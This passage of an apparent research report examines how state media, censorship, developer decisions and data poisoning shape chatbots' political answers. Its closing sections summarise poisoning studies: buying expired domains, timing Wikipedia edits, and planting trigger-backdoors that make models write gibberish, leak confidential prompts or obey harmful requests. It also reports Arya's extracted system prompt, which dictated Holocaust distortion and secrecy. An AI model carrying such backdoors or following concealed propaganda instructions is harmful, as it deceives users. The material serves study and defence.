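### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Sweden. Most of the text in such a language probably comes from one country's media, whereas text in Spanish reflects the media of many countries. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

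The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. For countries with the freest press, the answers either differed little or tended to be more critical in the national language. The pattern was much weaker for questions about named leaders, especially in the Claude models, which often avoided judging them.

The researchers also ran a smaller test for the same mechanism outside politics, asking three models, in each country's main language, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. Whatever the language, the most common answer followed the American schedule. But where the national schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o was more likely to give the national age if the country had nearly all of the language's speakers. The estimated rate was 16.8% for a country with 98% of the speakers and 8% for one with 60%.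 A health ministry's text apparently has more influence when there is less text from other countries in the same language, although even then the answers usually followed the American schedule.

### Results for newer models

The audits in the paper date from 2023 to early 2025. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers acknowledge that companies have since retired most of the models they tested. The team therefore reran several of the studies on models that were current when the paper appeared, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

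The main findings held. Messing (2026), a co-author of the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how favourable national-language answers are relative to English ones, across 38 countries (the original 37 and China). According to *Model Audit*, a page on the paper's companion website, every commercial model tested was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

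Changes in the methods affect some comparisons. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, explains that the new analysis uses six judge models for most systems and drops any question that a model refused to answer in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so the DeepSeek results leave out a third of the questions, probably the most sensitive ones.

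Messing also found that the newer models complete far more of the memorised phrases. Larger models generally memorise more, but part of the rise may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* notes that only the newer models were instructed to continue the text without commentary. The scoring also became more lenient, but for old and new models alike.

Comparing a model's answers between two languages can miss a strong slant that is similar in both. Messing had judges compare nine models' answers within each language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both. One might expect a similar slant in both languages from a company that must follow Chinese rules on political content.

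A model can even keep closer to the Chinese government's line in English than in Chinese. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* describes a test in which Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was asked whether negative foreign opinion of China is a national security risk. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the government manages public opinion, while the English answer kept closer to the official line. This was one question put to one model, but the result is not what one would expect from training text alone.

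### Other explanations for the language gap

A model's answers could differ between languages without any state influence. People who write in Chinese may think more highly of China than people who write in English, and a model that learns from both would reproduce the difference.

In the Llama experiment, scripted articles shifted the answers more than ordinary Chinese pages did, which partly weakens this objection. But ordinary pages shifted them too, so some of the gap probably comes from Chinese text in general. It is hard to say how much of the ordinary pages' effect is due to the state, because people in China also write those pages under censorship.

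The comparison between countries is stronger evidence against the explanation that writers everywhere favour their own country. If they did, Norwegian should produce more favourable answers about Norway, just as Turkmen does about Turkmenistan, but the results do not show this. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in each national language. Those answers generally did not follow the same pattern, although answers in the languages of less free countries somewhat favoured China. A correlation across 37 countries still cannot exclude other causes, because countries with little press freedom may also differ in wealth, for example, or in how much has been written in their languages.

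Translation could also explain the pattern, since it might make an answer sound warmer or colder. The researchers showed each pair of answers to the judge models once in each language and averaged the results. They also repeated the comparison with Spanish and with Chinese as the baseline instead of English. The pattern held in every case except Claude Sonnet with the Chinese baseline. It was somewhat weaker for the Claude models when the judge read the answers in the national language.

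The AI judges might also be biased, particularly when GPT-4o rates its own output, but the evidence is reassuring. The human raters found the same gap in GPT-3.5's answers about China. Correcting the AI judgements with a sample of human ones barely changed the estimates, and GPT-4o and Claude Opus rated the Claude models' answers very similarly.

Post-training is harder to rule out, because developers may train a model to be more cautious in one language than in another, and outsiders cannot inspect that training. Models do appear to refuse requests about some countries more often than others. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. Ten models refused an average of 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with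 restrictive speech laws, against 14% for five freer countries. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, it usually cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any requests.

A model that is cautious about a particular country should be cautious in every language, so its caution would largely cancel out when Waight and colleagues compare answers about the same country in two languages. The pattern also persisted in the newer audits, which excluded refusals. Post-training differences between languages remain possible, but state influence on the corpus explains more of the results: the copied text, the memorised passages, the Llama experiment and the link with press freedom.

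### How censorship changes a corpus

Scripted articles are the visible part of that influence, but a government can also change a corpus by removing text. Suppose 200 web pages praise a leader and 200 criticise him. If censors delete 150 of the critical pages, 80% of the remaining 250 pages praise him. To reach 80% by publishing alone, the government would have to add 600 pages of praise to the original 400.

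Deleting half of the critical pages raises the ratio of praise to criticism as much as doubling the pages of praise, and deleting nine tenths raises it as much as multiplying the praise by ten. In general, deleting a share r of the critical pages has the same effect on the ratio as multiplying the pages of praise by 1/(1 − r). This assumes that the pages are equally long and have equal weight in training.

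Removal is also harder to detect, because researchers can search a corpus for scripted articles but cannot count pages that someone deleted or never dared to write. Waight and colleagues say that their data capture only some of the state's direct intervention and almost none of its indirect effects. The 1.64% figure therefore likely understates the state's influence on Chinese text.

### Paywalls and blocked crawlers

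Independent news can be missing from training data even when nobody censors it. News publishers that depend on subscriptions put their articles behind paywalls, and many forbid AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, because the companies do not pay for access. State outlets need revenue less and want as many readers as possible, so they usually leave their pages open.

The largest study of the result is *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, by Li, Haider and colleagues (2026). They collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a family of public pretraining corpora also built from Common Crawl. They use "state media" more broadly than Waight's team, for any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so the term includes the BBC as well as Russia's RT. They took ratings of each outlet's independence from the State Media Monitor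 database and simplified them to two categories, state-controlled and independent.

In the English crawls, state-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share rose from about 40% to 60% in late 2016 because the number of pages from these outlets more than doubled. It rose again from late 2024 because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold as publishers opted out of crawling.

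The percentages are easy to misread, because state media of both kinds are a tiny part of the English web. Multiplying the two published shares shows what happened relative to the whole corpus:

| Share of English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| State-controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

State-controlled outlets held a slightly larger share of the corpus in 2025 than in 2013, after a peak around 2017. The bigger change was that independent public broadcasters nearly disappeared from it. The study does not cover private newspapers, whose paywalls and opt-outs may have changed the mix of news further. It also does not give state media's share of news pages alone, which would be more informative than its share of all web pages.

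The classification of outlets also affects the figures. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled, so even a Voice of America report from 2013 counts as state-controlled news. The United States has more English state media pages in the dataset than any other country, and 58% of them count as controlled under the 2025 ratings, compared with none under the 2024 ratings. The trend does not depend on the reclassification, since the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82% under the 2022 ratings.

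In some smaller languages, state media is a large part of everything available. The last column again multiplies the two published figures.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
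| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The table combines the outlets of all governments, so the Uyghur figure does not measure Beijing's share. A high share does not necessarily mean political control, as Norwegian Nynorsk shows. State media of both kinds make up 8.3% of all Turkmen-language pages, which fits the strong slant found for Turkmenistan in the country comparison.

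Li and colleagues put state media's share of Chinese pages at 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora and counted different things. Li and colleagues identified pages by the outlet's web address, so they missed official text on other sites, where most of the matches in CulturaX were. Their shares for other languages may understate the amount of official text for the same reason.

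Waight and colleagues believe that governments' influence on AI has so far been indirect and unintentional, because governments wrote and censored for human readers and developers later collected the resulting text. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, differs in that it is suspected of publishing for chatbots. The scripted articles are still propaganda, since they aim to influence beliefs, but their effect on foreign chatbots is probably a by-product. According to Good Authority, the researchers have no evidence of past attempts to influence AI deliberately but see every reason to expect them in future.

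### State media as a source for retrieval

Pages without paywalls also have an advantage when a chatbot searches the web. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American policy institute, reports that chatbots frequently send users to state media because prominent Western outlets are behind paywalls (FDD, 2026). This can happen even if the model has no slant.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on answers with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They gave the model state media articles on the subject, then asked it, in English and in the claimants' languages, to choose the country each territory belongs to. State outlets often describe such disputes in incompatible terms. In English reports on Crimea, for instance, Russian outlets wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it.

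In one version of the experiment, the articles came only from the country associated with the language of the question, so a question in Russian brought up only Russian outlets. This moved answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with the country's English-language articles, which are mostly written for foreigners. The experiment does not show whether this is because those articles are more partisan or because models give more weight to English text.

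In another version, the articles came from all the claimants. The answers then agreed more across languages and favoured the local claimant less, but they also agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. Overall, state media articles reduced agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 combinations of model and method, made little difference in 6 and increased it in 2. Wikipedia articles increased agreement in 7 of 8 combinations, which is unsurprising because Wikipedia was also the standard.

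The four models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh conflicting sources better. The tested models also had only state media to read, whereas an ordinary search would usually return other pages too. The single-country results are most relevant to languages in which one government's outlets supply most of what a search can find.

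## Developers and governments that choose the training data

The state media that Waight and colleagues traced probably reached foreign chatbots without anyone planning it. China also directly regulates which texts its own chatbot developers must leave out of training data, and state bodies supply them with approved text. In the United States, Elon Musk has announced a plan to rewrite the corpus behind Grok, and the federal government has set ideological conditions for the models it buys. A rule or an announcement about training data is weak evidence that the data caused a particular answer, because the same company usually also controls the post-training, the system prompt and any output filter.

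### China's rules for training data

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to any service that generates text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, obscenity and false information. Article 7 requires developers to use training data from lawful sources and to improve its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", which the measures do not define. If a service produces illegal content, the company must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from.

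A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to CEIAS, a Central European research institute, 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets tests for these duties. It lists 31 risks, which start with violations of socialist values and also include discrimination, commercial offences and breaches of privacy. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

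| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
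| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The first test can remove far more than the forbidden text, because a "source" may be a whole web domain. If 60 of the 1,000 articles on a foreign newspaper's site break a rule, the share is 6%, and a developer that follows the standard leaves out all 1,000, including 940 acceptable articles on subjects such as football and medicine. Filtering article by article would remove only the 60.

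The manual check is precise for its size. A corpus passes if no more than 160 of 4,000 randomly sampled items are unacceptable. If 5% of the corpus were unacceptable, the sample would contain about 200 such items, with a standard deviation of 14, and the corpus would pass only about once in 500 times. If 3.5% were unacceptable, it would pass about 96% of the time.

The limits are loose, though, if the aim is to keep a model ignorant of forbidden ideas. Official text made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, and a corpus could pass both checks with a similar share of forbidden text. Much of that text would concern privacy or copyright rather than politics, but a model could still learn what the government's critics think. Colville (2025) suggests in *China Chatbot 15* that the limits are loose because varied sources make a model more capable.

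The tests of the model's answers give companies less leeway, because the questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a chatbot must discuss these subjects acceptably and cannot simply decline everything about China. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reproduces sample test questions that appear to come from the committee behind the standard. One, listed under separatism, is about how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. Another is about when the concept of human rights can serve to destabilise a country.

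A companion standard covers only pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* and notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

It is uncertain how strictly the regulator enforces these rules. CSET doubts that it can enforce the more demanding parts of the main standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for web crawling. Two other companies improved the software that blocks sensitive content, which changed what users could see but not the training data.

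### Corpora of approved text

The government also supplies text. The Decoder reported on a politically approved dataset of 50 billion tokens, which registered users could download from the regulator's website. The dataset is too small to build a large model on, at less than 1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage of Olmo 3's pretraining. But a developer could repeat it or save it for the end of training, when it would have more influence.

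The Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, has been building a "mainstream values corpus" since 2023. State Media Monitor's profile of the newspaper, *People's Daily*, cites the newspaper's own claims that in June 2026 the corpus held more than 96 million texts and about 790,000 question-and-answer pairs, and that major Chinese developers were already using it. The pairs may matter more than the texts. They equal more than a third of the 2.1 million post-training examples in *Alignment Pretraining*, and a developer can use them directly to teach an assistant what to answer. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the pairs any model has learned from.

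Some customers want the official style. In *推动媒体深度融合 提高舆论引导能力* (June 2026), the newspaper described a writing system that draws on this corpus and serves Party offices, government bodies and state companies. An official who uses it to draft a notice is asking for approved language, much like the WildChat users who needed a school essay.

These projects aim to improve Chinese models as well as to serve political ends. Chinese is under-represented on the web, and better Chinese text makes better Chinese models. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) attributes both aims to version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, a curated collection that presumably adds books, magazines and government documents to web pages. *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) reports that language data looks like a "more winnable" contest for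 China while the United States restricts China's access to technology. *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026) reports that China also intends to export such data. A foreign developer that adopted it would be deliberately training on selected text, rather than collecting state media by accident.

### What Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

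When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The difference in accuracy was less uniform. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, but Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the 6% to 10% range of the American models. Some errors were inventions, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. An apology and a refusal might have led a user who had never heard of Liu to suspect censorship, but this answer would give them no reason to.

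Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, announced this result with a statement that "American AI dominates", so it had an interest in the comparison. However, Pan and Xu's independent results make the direction of the difference credible.

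A model's slant can depend heavily on the language of the question. In a later test, CAISI measured how many of the party's talking points a model's answers agreed with. For Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so someone who tried the model only in Spanish might miss the slant.

### Data, later training or a filter?

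None of these audits examined the models' training directly. Pan and Xu tried to narrow down the cause of the refusals in two ways. They reasoned that if Chinese-language text were responsible, the models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, which a general weakness of Chinese models would have affected too. The two groups differed much less on these.

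Neither test can rule out the training corpus as the cause. In the Llama experiment, Chinese articles also changed the model's English answers, so the corpus could produce similar behaviour in both languages. Censorship targets text about sensitive subjects, so a censored corpus would also mainly affect answers to sensitive questions. The form of the response is better evidence. A model that has never read about a dissident tends to guess, as it might about any obscure person, while a stock apology seems more likely to come from post-training or a filter. Pan and Xu do not make a causal claim, though they consider the regulations an important likely factor.

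DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by further training the base version of its V3 model, so R1 and the V3 assistant share a pretraining corpus. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that V3 censored only about 13% of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. Most of R1's refusals on these prompts must therefore have come from something after pretraining. The test exaggerates the difference between the models because it left out any prompts that only V3 would censor.

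R1 then became stricter. Colville told Global Voices that in early 2025 it would list China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in detail. After the May update, its answers gave less information and defended China's position more firmly. DeepSeek built the update on the same base model, which again suggests that the change came from training done after the base model.

Colville also quotes DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its V2 model, which describes filtering "contentious content, such as values influenced by regional cultures" out of the training data to reduce bias. The paper's only example is American culture. Colville suspects that the filter treated human rights as one of these regional values. This is plausible, but the paper does not list what the company removed.

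The refusals therefore come largely from post-training and filters, but the origin of the more subtle slant is harder to establish. Some developers have altered DeepSeek's models to stop them refusing, and Colville, Yang and colleagues found that the altered versions still presented the official line on many subjects. The researchers tested models from ten companies, including some that foreign firms had built on Chinese models, and found official guidance in every company's models. Their study is qualitative, so it does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter this guidance.

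### Can a later developer remove the slant?

This matters outside China because many companies build on Chinese models. According to *Guided Intelligence*, Alibaba's Qwen models were the starting point for 39% of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025. The licences generally let a company build a product on such a model without naming the model.

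The best-known attempt at removal is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Its staff listed about 300 subjects that China censors, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 further on factual answers. The company reported that the new model discussed these subjects freely and reasoned as well as R1. Because Perplexity chose both the training subjects and the test, its result is strongest for refusals on well-known topics.

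Retraining can leave some propaganda in a model. Colville tried a DeepSeek model that a Californian company had evidently retrained to be more balanced. Its answers about Taiwan were more factual than the original's, but in both Chinese and English they still included the claim that the island had been Chinese territory "since ancient times".

Another option is to train a separate model on a Chinese model's output. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by CTGT, a San Francisco company. CTGT trained a "student" on text from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about something else. DeepSeek denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student acknowledged the camps. CTGT sells models made by this method, though not from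 Chinese originals, and it tested only one pair of models. The result fits research on subliminal learning, which found that preferences transfer poorly between models with different origins. It is less reassuring about training data that openly discusses China.

### Grok and Grokipedia

The public can easily mistake a change to a chatbot's prompt for a change to its training data, as a 2025 incident at Musk's company xAI shows. Its chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation on 14 May, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The change involved no new training data, and some of Grok's replies even disputed the claim they had raised. The behaviour stopped once xAI reversed the change, and the company later began publishing Grok's system prompts.

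A month later, Musk wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He also invited users to contribute "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. The plan would change the wording of documents throughout the training corpus, and the model's owner would decide what counted as an error.

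The changes to Grok that outsiders could observe in the following weeks came from its instructions. In July xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Within days the chatbot was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. The company said that a faulty update to the code around the model had made Grok imitate users' extremist posts, and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

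In September 2025, *The New York Times* used the published prompts to test Grok on 41 political questions under successive versions of its instructions. By the 11 July version, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues. A few sentences of instruction could therefore shift the model's politics, though not entirely predictably.

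Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, is the closest thing to a published part of the rewritten corpus. Triedman and Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared it with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Much of the text closely followed Wikipedia, but articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed from Wikipedia's more than other articles did. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and it cited the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront dozens of times.

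Elbouanani and colleagues found that training Qwen models on Grokipedia's articles changed which users the models agreed with. But xAI doesn't publish Grok's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Musk's plan the company has carried out, or separate the plan's effect on Grok from that of the prompts.

### Slant without an announcement

Most developers announce no political aim, but their models still differ politically. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked a range of popular models to describe several thousand political figures, without requesting an opinion, and then had each model rate how favourably its own description portrayed the person. They later extended the test to all six official UN languages. Asking for descriptions avoids a weakness of questionnaires, which force a model to take a position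 it might never express in ordinary use.

The judgements differed between models from different parts of the world and between languages within the same model. Judgements of figures associated with progressive values also differed between American models, in ways that matched the public reputations of their developers.

The title of Buyl and colleagues' paper goes further than its method supports. A company's home country influences the web pages it collects, the people it hires to rate answers and the laws it obeys, and the models' descriptions can't show which of these made the difference or whether anyone intended it. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a model would be neutral if developers stopped interfering, and Buyl and colleagues are wary of regulations that promise a neutral model.

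### The American order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order contrasts neutrality with "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

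The order's supporters cite Google's Gemini, which produced images of racially diverse popes and Vikings in early 2024. Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. The supporters argue that a government paying for information may insist on accuracy and need not buy a vendor's politics. The leftward imbalance in Olmo 3's post-training data gives their concern some support, but it is not evidence of intent, and the order bans only deliberate bias.

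Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object that the order takes a side because it labels one movement's ideas as dogma and mentions no equivalent on the right. Companies might also change the model they sell to everyone, because keeping a separate version for the government is expensive, and a purchasing rule would then influence what private citizens read. If officials have no agreed measure of neutrality, a company's safest course is to avoid answers that the current administration dislikes.

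The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 that softened some of this. Agencies must request a model's usage policy, a summary of its training and known risks, and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more detail about system prompts and tests for bias, but the guidance discourages demands for sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

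An American company that ignores the order may lose federal contracts but can still offer its chatbot to the public, while a Chinese company needs the regulator's acceptance before it can launch a public service. The American rules also have no equivalent of China's 5% limit on forbidden text in a data source. They could still affect training data indirectly if companies choose text with future federal contracts in mind.

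### When open advocacy becomes propaganda

Some developers advertise the slant of their AI products. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions from a library of Catholic documents and cites the passages it uses. Its outlook comes mainly from the documents it retrieves rather than from its training data. Someone who asks it about divorce expects the Church's teaching and can look up the source.

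Like a parish priest, the developers of Magisterium AI want to influence belief and are open about whose view they present. Their aim is religious instruction rather than politics, so Magisterium AI is not propaganda as Klincewicz and colleagues define it.

Arya, a chatbot from the far-right social network Gab, is a harder case because Gab advertises its politics, so few users can have expected a neutral assistant. But in 2024 users got Arya to reveal its system prompt, in which Gab instructed it to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated and to keep its instructions confidential. Arya's answers about the Holocaust are still manipulative, because Gab concealed that it had dictated what Arya would say on a question of historical fact.

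The American order applies a similar test when it permits judgements that users can readily see. But disclosure is an incomplete test. *People's Daily* has never hidden that it speaks for the Party, yet its articles are still propaganda because they deliberately omit evidence and many of their readers have little access to other sources. An openly partisan chatbot can also produce propaganda by inventing facts or omitting the best objections. A label also has to reach people who use products built on the model. If a company builds a homework helper on a model that repeats an official line on Taiwan and never names that model, pupils get the same answers without the warning.

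## How much planted text it takes to change a model

An outsider who can only publish web pages has much less control over a model than its developer or a regulator does. The outsider's text has to get into a corpus that someone else collects and filters, and even then it is only a tiny part of the training data. Researchers have estimated how often planted text gets in, and have trained models on known amounts of it to see what changes.

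### Getting text into a corpus

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested this assumption on ten public collections of images. The publishers distributed lists of web addresses rather than the images, and some of those addresses were on expired domains. The researchers calculated that someone could have spent $60 on these domains and gained control of 0.01% of the images in either of two collections with hundreds of millions of entries. They found no sign that anyone had done so.

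The researchers also looked at Wikipedia, which publishes regular copies of its articles. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a copy made during those minutes preserves it. By a conservative estimate, an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. The researchers warned Wikipedia and the maintainers of the image collections. Six of the collections now let users check whether an image has changed since it was listed.

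The danger that malicious Wikipedia edits pose to a language model depends on how much of its training corpus comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts Wikipedia's share of an earlier Olmo corpus at 4.3%, which would expose almost 0.3% of that corpus to tampering. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 corpus, so the same edits would affect about 0.004% of documents. Most of a modern corpus comes from the wider web, where an outsider can't predict which pages a developer will keep.

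### Planted behaviours that survive post-training

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether planted text still affects a model after post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1% of this, or 100 million tokens. They then post-trained the models on clean data. Three of the four behaviours they planted depended on a trigger in the user's message.

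| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Measurable after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring a product, or getting a factual comparison wrong | No | Yes |

The planted preferences are the closest to propaganda because they can affect anyone who asks about the subject. The researchers chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. They wrote 50 questions about each, planted answers to 40, and kept the other 10 for testing. After post-training, the models gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite more often than clean models did. One model generated an answer that Texas is smaller than California, with made-up areas for both.

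If the researchers divided the planted text evenly, each comparison received about a million tokens, which is a lot of text for one claim about printers or rivers. They also tried much smaller amounts and found that 0.001% of the training data was enough, but only to make the model produce gibberish.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that planting simple triggered behaviours does not become harder as the corpus grows, as it would if an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus. Each of these documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens.

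With 250 planted documents in their training data, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Planting 100 documents did not reliably produce this behavior in any of the models. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

In two further experiments, the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

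Souly and colleagues did not test whether behaviours planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In their experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, calls the planted behaviours "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

Others have repeated the number without these limits. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, took part in the research, but its summary, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, does not mention that the models had only learned to write gibberish. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group, wrote in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an article about political propaganda, that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. In *Why Data Provenance will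 Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley compares poisoned data to drops that spread throughout a water system.

The planted documents had no noticeable effect unless the trigger was present, and an ordinary user would never type it. The experiment is therefore no evidence that 250 articles praising a government would make a chatbot praise it.

### Why an opinion takes more text than a trigger

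The difference follows from the way a model learns probabilities. Suppose that a corpus already contains N passages that bear on a question, and that a share p of them favour one side. If an outsider adds n passages that all favour that side, its share becomes

(pN + n) / (N + n)

To raise the share to a target t, the outsider needs

n = N(t − p) / (1 − t)

The planted text makes up 100% of the examples of a trigger phrase, however large the rest of the corpus is, because the phrase appears nowhere else. The model still has to see enough examples to learn the pattern, which is probably why planting only 100 documents failed.

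Suppose 100,000 passages in the training data discuss a disputed law, 40% of them favourably. Adding 250 favourable passages raises that share to 40.15%. Raising it to 50% would take 20,000 passages, or 200,000 in a corpus with ten times as much text about the law. But if only 100 passages discuss the law, again 40% of them favourably, adding 250 would raise the share to 83%. Real models don't follow these shares exactly, but the calculation shows why the same number of planted passages can be enough for a trigger and far too few for a well-known controversy.

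Experiments with false facts fit this account. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the proportion of false ones. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the figure was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. The number of false statements rose with their share, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. The models retained specialised facts better than common ones, which is some evidence against the idea that obscure subjects are always easier to influence. On the real web, however, fewer true statements support obscure facts.

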